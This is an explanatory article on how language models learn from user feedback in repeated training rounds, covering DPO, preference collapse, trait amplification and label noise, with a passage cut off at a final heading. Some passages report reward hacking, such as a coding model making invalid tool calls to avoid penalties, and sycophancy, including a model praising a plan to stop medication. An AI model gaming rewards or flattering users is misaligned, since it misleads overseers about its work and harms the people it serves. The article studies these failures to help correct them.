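# Learning from user feedback without losing what users care about: biases in online preference learning and how to correct them

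## How a language model learns from its users' reactions

Online preference learning trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers, people rate or compare them, and the developer updates the model on the result. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The people may be paid annotators or the product's own users. Users give feedback as they use the product, for example when they tap a thumbs-up, copy a paragraph, correct a draft, or rephrase a question. A user signal is any such action that a developer records and uses as feedback. Meta, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have all described training on user signals.

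User feedback is attractive because it is cheap, plentiful, and comes from the people the product is for. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study done in collaboration with eBay, makes this case but also found that current feedback tools are often hard to find and use unclear terms.

### One training round

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". They treat it as a probability distribution. For each prompt, every possible answer has some chance of appearing, and training changes those chances.

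*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta took a policy through 15 versions for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, people write to the characters, the current policy answers, and Meta logs the conversations. There are far too many to train on, so the team filters them for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the sample. The logs also contain feedback, such as whether the user gave an answer a thumbs-up or wrote again within ten minutes. Annotators read some of the conversations and rank alternative answers. The team uses this data to train reward models, which score answers, and then updates the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After offline checks, Meta tests the new version on a random group of users for seven days. Once Meta deploys it, its conversations supply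 the data for the next round.

Each version of the model determines which answers users see and react to, so a bias in their feedback can compound from one round to the next.

Rounds can be much shorter than Meta's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a round takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Short rounds help keep the data "on-policy", meaning that the current policy generated the answers used to train it. Each update relies on an estimate of which changes would raise the reward, and the simplest such estimates are valid only for on-policy data. After every update the old answers are slightly out of date, and training on them raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

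In the simplest case, the developer turns a user's reaction into an update by assigning it a number as a reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains this with Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests code that the programmer can accept or ignore. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training then makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward to train a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

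### Where the idea came from

Before chatbots, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011) developed this approach for web search in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*. If a search engine shows the results A, B, C, D, E and the user clicks on C and D, it is reasonable to infer that the user would have preferred the order C, D, A, B, E. The system never observes how useful either list was, and the inferred list is probably not the best possible one.

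The two researchers proved that this weak kind of feedback can be enough. They assumed a simple linear model of usefulness, and feedback that closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the list shown and the best list. If an algorithm keeps adjusting towards the inferred lists, its average shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Errors in the feedback add a separate term to this guarantee, and more rounds alone do not remove it, so if clicks mislead at a constant rate, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall never reaches zero.

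In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) tested whether moving the results a user clicked to the top of the list improves the ranking. They used data from 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions using Google, and compared the original and reordered lists using relevance judgments from five assessors. The reordered list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all.

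Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. The model drafts a text, such as a reply to a customer complaint, and the user edits it before sending. The method assumes only that the edited version is usually better than the draft, so every edit provides a comparison that nobody had to label. In tests on three tasks, the model learned faster from these edits than from pairs in which it had written both texts, because a user's edit points towards a better text that the model would otherwise have to find by chance.

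### Fixed datasets, annotators and users

Developers can also train on preferences without a loop, by collecting a fixed set of comparisons once and training on that. This is simpler and easier to check, but the comparisons cover only the answers that existed when annotators made them. If the updated model develops a new fault, the dataset may contain nothing that would correct it. Online learning gathers judgments on what the model writes now, but it also lets the model's current tendencies shape its own training data.

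Developers must also choose whose judgments to use, a choice that search engineers faced first. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (Oosterhuis, 2020) explains that expert annotations are expensive, go out of date and often disagree with what users want. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect and reflect real preferences, but they are noisy and are also affected by things other than preference.

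Much the same trade-off holds for chatbots. Annotators follow written guidelines and typically compare two answers side by side, while a user sees one answer and usually doesn't react to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. They nonetheless built a model to predict that reaction and used its score directly as one of three rewards, alongside annotator-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. There is no settled practice, even within Meta. Nie and colleagues, who also work there, found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, relied mainly on annotators' rankings, and in the end used predictions of user behaviour only to help select training examples.

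### Turning comparisons into scores

Suppose someone cooking in the mountains asks a chatbot why pasta takes so long there, gets two answers, and prefers answer A. Answer A is friendly and a hundred words long, but it incorrectly states that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude. Answer B correctly explains in one plain sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there, so the pasta cooks more slowly.

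The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

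The function σ converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that people choose A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the gap matters. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

A heart or a thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing it with another, so it needs a different model. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million logged messages to estimate the probability that an answer receives a heart, and used that probability as the score.

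### What one label hides

The pasta answers differ in warmth, length and accuracy. These are preference features, or properties of an answer that can make people prefer it. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) sort preference features into five groups (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness) of five features each. Style, for instance, includes clarity and conciseness. They point out that a label such as "A is better" reflects at most the feature that dominated the choice, without recording which one that was.

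Different combinations of effects can produce the same preference. Suppose A's advantage over B is 1 point. Warmth may have added 1.5 points and length 0.5, while the mistake subtracted 1. Or warmth may have added nothing and length 2, while the mistake subtracted 1. Or the user may never have noticed the mistake, and warmth and length each added 0.5. All three explanations predict that people choose A 73% of the time, so repeating this comparison a thousand times could not show which is right. Yet each implies a different way to write the next answer. Other comparisons could help, such as one between a warm short answer and a cool long one, but the data will contain few of these if warm answers are nearly always long.

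A familiar case is length bias, a tendency to favour longer answers by more than the extra length improves their quality. To limit it, Nie and colleagues filter their comparison pairs by how much the two answers differ in length. They also filter pairs by the difference in the number of emoji.

### Updating the policy without letting it run away

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. But reward models are only dependable on answers resembling those in their training data, and a policy that chases the score alone can end up far outside that range, or give the same high-scoring answer every time. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before the update:

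$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

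In a simplified version of the earlier pasta question, A and B are the only possible answers. The reference model gives each half the time, A scores 2 and B scores 1, and β is 1. A policy identical to the reference model has an average score of 1.5 and no penalty. A policy that always gives A scores 2 but has a penalty of 0.69, so its total is 1.31, which is worse than the reference model's 1.5. The best policy gives A 73% of the time, with an average score of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62.

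The formula for this best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A lower β makes the policy favor high-reward answers more strongly. With β at 0.5, the share of A rises to 88%, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99.9%. The model can therefore end up giving A nearly every time, even though only 73% of people prefer it.

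Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula to do away with the separate reward model. They turned it around, so that it expresses the score of an answer through the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) comes from the rescaling and is very hard to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference in scores matters. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which training makes as small as possible on average over all comparisons of a preferred answer y_w with a rejected answer y_l:

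$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1. The implied probability of the recorded choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 1, the implied probability is now 80% and the loss is 0.22. This pair's influence on further training falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so a larger share of the training goes to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

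DPO as first published trains on a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the latest policy writes two answers to each prompt in a new batch, the better answer is chosen, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The new policy then repeats the process with another batch. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, each round used 5,000 prompts. After an initial set of 10,000 labelled comparisons, the better answer was chosen using either a reward model or the policy's own implied scores. Real users do not take part in experiments like these, so we learn less from them about real users than about how a loop behaves.

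### Signal, preference and welfare

The signal, the user's preference and the user's welfare are separate things that are easy to confuse. The signal is what the system recorded, such as a heart on an answer. The preference is what the user would rather have had at that moment. Welfare is how well off the user is, regardless of what they clicked. In the pasta example, a heart on answer A may reflect a sincere preference, even though the user is left with a false belief about boiling water.

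Users' reactions often do not reflect their preferences. Most people who like an answer do not react to it, and those who do may mean something else. Han and colleagues noticed that users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, which is not obviously a judgement of the last message. They describe the heart as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Follow-up messages have similar problems. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats an answer's usefulness to the user as a hidden quantity, and assumes only that answers get better on average after a message that contains feedback. In any single conversation, though, the model may misread the message, or the user may have moved on to the next step of the task.

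Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Meta saw a mild case when it put too much weight on predicted hearts, and the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Cursor saw two cases with Composer. It had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

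Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users trying to get something done will not tolerate them. This seems right for broken tool calls but is less convincing for tricks that users enjoy.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or against their interests, is the obvious example. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI listed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes that may have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

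## Why repeated training rounds favour some features over others

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer warm answers and 40% prefer plain ones. Training on their choices can produce a model that gives warm answers 98% of the time, even if the reward model captures the users' preferences perfectly. Repeated over several rounds, training can produce the same effect from a much weaker preference. Both results follow from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

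### How one update changes a feature's share

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by comparing the gain and the penalty from making an answer slightly more likely. The gain is the answer's score, and the penalty grows as the policy's probability for that answer rises above the reference model's. At the best policy, the gain minus the penalty is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the policy. Solving this condition for the policy gives the formula.

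To see what this does to a feature such as warmth, divide the possible answers into warm ones and plain ones. Assume that warmth adds the same amount Δ to the score of any answer, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If p is the share of warm answers, then p/(1 − p) is the odds of warmth, and the update multiplies these odds by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{new}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

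In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 preference for warm answers over plain ones corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose the reference model writes warm and plain answers equally often. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 1.5, so the new mix is 60/40, the same as the preference. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the new mix is 98/2.

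*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51/49 preference would produce a 98/2 mix. Training usually stops well short of the best policy, so these figures describe the policy that training moves towards, not how fast the model gets there.

Whether a 98/2 mix is a problem depends on the feature. If the feature is accuracy, the developer wants it in every answer, even if only 60% of users notice the difference. The answer is less clear for matters of taste. When users are split 60/40 between two styles, a model that always uses the majority's preferred style matches the user's taste 60% of the time, while one that picks styles at random in the same 60/40 mix matches it only 52% of the time. So always using the majority's style isn't obviously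 a mistake, unless the model can predict which users want which style. But the other 40% of users then almost never get what they want, and the model's next batch of answers will contain very few plain ones to learn from.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually eliminates the answers that a minority prefers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model built from people's judgements.) The paper's main point is that even a perfect reward model does not prevent this. In general, the policy matches users' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model does not already favour some answers. For example, if β is 1 and users prefer warm answers 60/40, training raises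 the share of warm answers to 93% when the reference model's share is 90%, but only to 14% when it is 10%.

The researchers looked for such leanings in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the reference model's probabilities for them. One answer was very often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence of lost minority views than it may seem, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or chunks of text, and so shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Two long answers can therefore have very different probabilities even if the model favours neither of the features they represent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may be the cause.

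One remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. In theory, the best policy then matches the reward model's preferences exactly. The first version ruined OPT-1.3B's fluency because most possible strings of text are gibberish. A second version applies the new term only to answers that are plausible under the reference model. It reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard training.

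Xiao and colleagues trace the bias to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make matters worse. They also show that a policy that maximises only the average score will always give the highest-scoring answer, even if people prefer it by only 51 to 49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to maximising the average reward. The penalty counteracts the collapse, but it also passes on the reference model's leanings. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on planning tasks. The variety of the model's outputs kept falling unless training included a KL penalty, which preserved part of the original variety but reduced accuracy on the training tasks.

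Training can also amplify common features more than rare ones that users like just as much. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" loop, in which outcomes that the policy already produces often receive a stronger learning signal. Suppose 50% of answers are warm, 10% are witty and 40% are neither, and users like warmth and wit equally. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards each type of answer is its share multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average, so the push towards warmth is five times as strong as the push towards wit. Training to the exact optimum would remove this imbalance, because equal scores preserve the reference model's ratio of warm to witty answers. If a round stops early, the imbalance remains, and if the new policy becomes the next reference model, the distorted ratio becomes the new baseline.

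### What happens over several rounds

The effect of further rounds depends on which model serves as the reference. If the developer keeps the original reference model and the reward stays the same, the best policy is also the same after every round. But in iterative DPO, developers often reset the reference to the latest policy at the start of each round. Each round then multiplies the odds again, so after n rounds:

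$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times e^{n\Delta/\beta}$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) put the same result another way in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: n rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by n. For example, four rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.025. Kim, Yun and colleagues point out that as the number of rounds grows, the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring answer.

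The table below follows two features over four rounds. Users favour one, which starts at a 30% share, and disfavour the other, which starts at 20%. The size of Δ/β is 0.5 for both. With β at 0.1, that corresponds to a preference of only about 51 to 49.

| Round | Favoured feature, reference reset each round | Favoured feature, original reference kept | Disfavoured feature, reference reset each round | Answer pairs that differ on the disfavoured feature |
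|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 13% | 23% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 3% | 6% |

Evidence on whether resets do harm in practice is mixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that resets the reference each round, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 40.8% after one round to 43.8% after three, then fell to 42.9% after five. They also tested a corrected version, which reduces the reward by part of what the policy has already learned. That version was still improving after five rounds, when it reached 44.1%. They predicted this pattern, but the differences are only about one percentage point.

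Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that resets can help a lot. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Resets raised the win rate of the smallest Pythia model they tested from 62% to 78%. Two other models improved by 8 and 16 points, and a fourth did not improve. Lowering β without resets could not match these gains, so the equivalence above describes where training would end up, not the path it takes. The researchers attribute the gains to continued training after the reward levels off, which moves the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The next round then starts from there. The gains came from reinforcement learning against a reward model, and resets made little difference with DPO.

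Neither study shows what happened to individual features, because each judged quality by overall scores, which can rise while the mix of features narrows.

### The loss of contrast

A model can learn about a feature from a comparison only if the two answers differ on it. If a share p of answers has the feature and the policy writes both answers independently, the fraction of pairs that differ is 2p(1 − p). As the last column of the table shows, this fraction drops from 32% to 6% when the share of a disfavoured feature falls from 20% to 3%. A round of 5,000 comparisons then has about 320 informative pairs instead of 1,600.

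This matters most if the early feedback was misleading. Suppose users at first react badly to caveats, then come to value them after acting on some overconfident advice. By the fourth round, only about one comparison in sixteen would pair an answer that has a caveat with one that doesn't, and only those comparisons could reveal the change. Ratings of single answers have the same weakness, since only about 33 in a thousand rated answers would include a caveat. The shortage of contrasting pairs slows the feature's decline, because few comparisons remain that push against it, but it slows any recovery just as much.

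### Where the simple model breaks down

The calculations so far assume that the reward gap stays constant and that features are independent. Both assumptions often fail for real features.

The gap may shrink as a feature grows. Someone who enjoys one emoji may dislike ten, and a phrase that seemed charming in the first week can become irritating by the fourth. In that case growth slows, and it stops when users no longer prefer more of the feature.

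The gap can also widen if retraining the reward model on the latest answers makes its errors worse instead of correcting them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how this can happen. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed during each policy update, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Feedback on those answers then trains the next reward model and can reinforce the original error. In small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. A penalty that accounts for how the policy's answers will change the next reward model prevented the problem in simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B. The mathematics assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to the data, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

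When two features are correlated, a preference for one can make the other more common too. Suppose users prefer warm answers and do not care about length, but 80% of warm answers are long compared with 40% of plain ones. If the share of warm answers rises from 30% to 76%, as in the table, the share of long answers rises from 52% to 70%. Length is then a spurious feature, because it became more common even though users had no preference for it.

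### A test with seeded traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when each version is trained on the previous version's outputs. An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing further. They studied seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a form of misalignment that involved giving risky financial advice.

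In each experiment, the team first seeded a model with one trait by training it on a small set of examples. That model then wrote new examples, which the team used to train the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test prompts per trait, rating the trait's strength and the writing's coherence out of 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait scored at least 15 points higher than in the seeded model.

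In the first setting, supervised fine-tuning, each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's chat answers. Every cycle restarted from the initial model, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the generated text. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and when they did grow, the growth was sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the team repeated set-ups that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in only 1 of 170. Sycophancy also grew in some runs, and the affected models still wrote fluently while praising plans such as stopping medication.

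The second setting used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate on a small scale how models train on web text written by other models. The team tested three traits on four models. Only 12 of the 270 runs showed amplification, and the effect often disappeared when the amount of data changed slightly.

DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. The experiments tested four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with β between 0.025 and 0.4. When each cycle continued from the previous model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew reliably across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth almost vanished. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large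 dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

These results fit the odds formula well. Imitation does not favour more of a trait, so Δ is zero and the odds should stay constant, apart from copying errors. DPO adds a preference, and its effects accumulate when each cycle continues from the latest model. The team also ran document training without restarts and found no clear amplification, which suggests that continual training is not enough to cause amplification on its own. However, Roe and colleagues always used each cycle's starting model as its reference model, so restarting changed both, and the experiment cannot show which matters more.

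Amplification usually made the writing worse. Some supervised runs ended in strings of lucky emoji. Under DPO, coherence scores fell less, but sentences became very short and repetitive. The researchers see this trade-off as a natural safeguard, since an incoherent model is easy to spot. This is only partly reassuring for developers using DPO, because their models could become noticeably more biased while still appearing to work. The range of words the model might plausibly write next also widened at first as the trait grew, so a general measure of variety could miss this kind of drift.

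No users rated answers in these experiments, which always treated the newer model's answer as the preferred one, however extreme it had become. Users might like slightly more optimism but object to talk of golden threads and destiny. The study therefore shows the effect of a constant one-way preference, but not whether users have one. Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate, because people may consistently prefer agreeable answers, but they did not test it under DPO. They also used small datasets (at most 160 pairs per cycle in the main DPO runs) and single-turn prompts, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a real product.

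### When some of the labels are wrong

User feedback contains many errors. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) studied how such errors affect three rounds of iterative DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on conversations from a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. After each round, the current policy wrote new answers, and a separate reward model chose the better one in each pair. They then swapped a fixed fraction of the labels at random. Each round's policy became the next round's reference model. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before any DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

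| Labels swapped | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The bottom two rows match what the odds formula predicts. When half of the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and the model stays close to where it began. When 70% are wrong, the data consistently favour the worse answer, and each round makes the model worse.

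The rows for 10% and 30% are harder to explain. Random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. With 10% of labels swapped, for example, a 60/40 preference looks like 58/42. The formula predicts slower progress, but the win rate fell in the third round. Fu and Xue argue that errors accumulate because each flawed policy becomes the reference for the next. In the 10% case, the fall from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance, since the test set had only 1,000 prompts, but the fall from 57.4% to 51.1% on prompts from a different dataset is much harder to attribute to chance.

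One remedy is to build each new reference model by averaging the parameters of all the earlier policies, with weights learned from preference data. This raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% with 10% of labels swapped, and from 53.2% to 58.9% with 30% swapped. With 70% swapped, the win rate was still only 46.4%, so the method could not produce improvement from mostly wrong labels. It also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% when no labels were wrong, so some of the benefit must come from something other than resistance to noise, perhaps from keeping the policy closer to its earlier versions.

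Random swaps are also a mild kind of error. Users' mistakes often favour the same kind of answer, as when many people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Training treats a shared mistake like any other preference, so the mistake compounds too.

### Why fresh data still helps

Kim, Yun and colleagues explain why going back to a fixed dataset to avoid these problems would have a drawback. Their argument concerns coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent those the ideal policy would give.

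Suppose users would love a certain kind of worked example, but the initial model includes one in 1% of its answers. Only 2% of answer pairs will then differ on this feature. If the first round raises the feature's share to 10% of answers, 18% of pairs will differ, so the model learns about worked examples nine times as efficiently in the second round. This is the opposite of the loss of contrast, because online learning produces more data about a favoured feature while it is still rare. With a fixed dataset, the share of differing pairs would stay at 2%.

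The researchers proved a version of this for a simplified class of policies. Let C measure how poorly the initial model covers the ideal policy's answers, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. In the worst case, a method that learns only from the initial model's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε². Online DPO needs roughly the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the initial one. If C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.1, the first method needs about 100,000 comparisons and online DPO about 5,000. These figures leave out constants and some smaller factors, so only the contrast between them is meaningful.

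In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, online DPO improved steadily over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, three rounds of online DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. The online runs also used more distinct answers, so part of their advantage may come from having more data rather than fresher data.

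The guarantee holds only if the source of feedback is accurate. Otherwise, online learning converges on whatever that source prefers. The guarantee also does not cover resets, in which the previous policy replaces the original model as the reference, because the analysis keeps the original model as the reference throughout. Kim, Yun and colleagues advise against such resets. A developer can follow this advice and still collect new answers from the latest model in every round, and can also limit the size of each update.

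The guarantee also requires the ideal policy to retain some variety on every feature, and it takes more comparisons as that variety shrinks. To avoid this requirement, the researchers propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution of prompts and answers, designed in advance to be informative about all the features. They proved that two rounds are then enough for their simplified policies, but did not test this version on a language model.

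## Choosing which user reactions to learn from

Online training moves a model towards whatever the feedback favors, so the choice of user signal largely determines which features of its answers become stronger. Signals in a chat product include ratings, emoji reactions, copied text, continued conversation, return visits the next week, and follow-up messages explaining what was wrong.

Deliberate feedback is the rarest kind. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, but expressed satisfaction or frustration in their messages on about 8%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 dislikes, 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated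 ones.

The more common signals are harder to interpret. Someone who repeats a request may be unhappy with the answer or may just want another version. Hong and colleagues point out that people share answers they like, but also answers they want to complain about. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and also bother to act, so an answer that nobody copied counts as missing data rather than as a bad answer.

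| Signal | What it records | How often it occurs | Features it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A deliberate verdict on one answer | 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant | Accuracy; dislikes often concern wordiness |
| Heart emoji | A warm reaction to one message | About 0.1% of messages at Meta | Cheerful tone, farewells |
| Continued chatting | Whether the user writes again | Available for every answer | Questions, provocation |
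| Return visit | Whether the user comes back days later | Once per user and period | Hard to trace to any one answer |
| Copying | That the user took the text | Varies with the task | Probably reusable text, such as code and drafts |
| Follow-up message | What the user wants changed, or wants next | Negative in 7% to 17% of cases, positive in about 1% | Whatever that user asked for |

Products could also record subtler behaviour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements and gaze carried more weight than answer length in a model that predicts which answer a person prefers. But few users are likely to accept eye tracking in an ordinary chatbot.

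### How the signal changes the answers

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several signals using logs from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would draw that reaction. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled the behaviour in the replies. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

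| Reaction the classifier aims for | Lead over ordinary replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

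Aiming for any reply made the chatbot more controversial and no better, perhaps because provocation gets responses. Aiming for joy halved the share of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per signal, so the differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance.

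Another weakness of continued chatting as a signal in work tools is that a developer who keeps writing may be stuck. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

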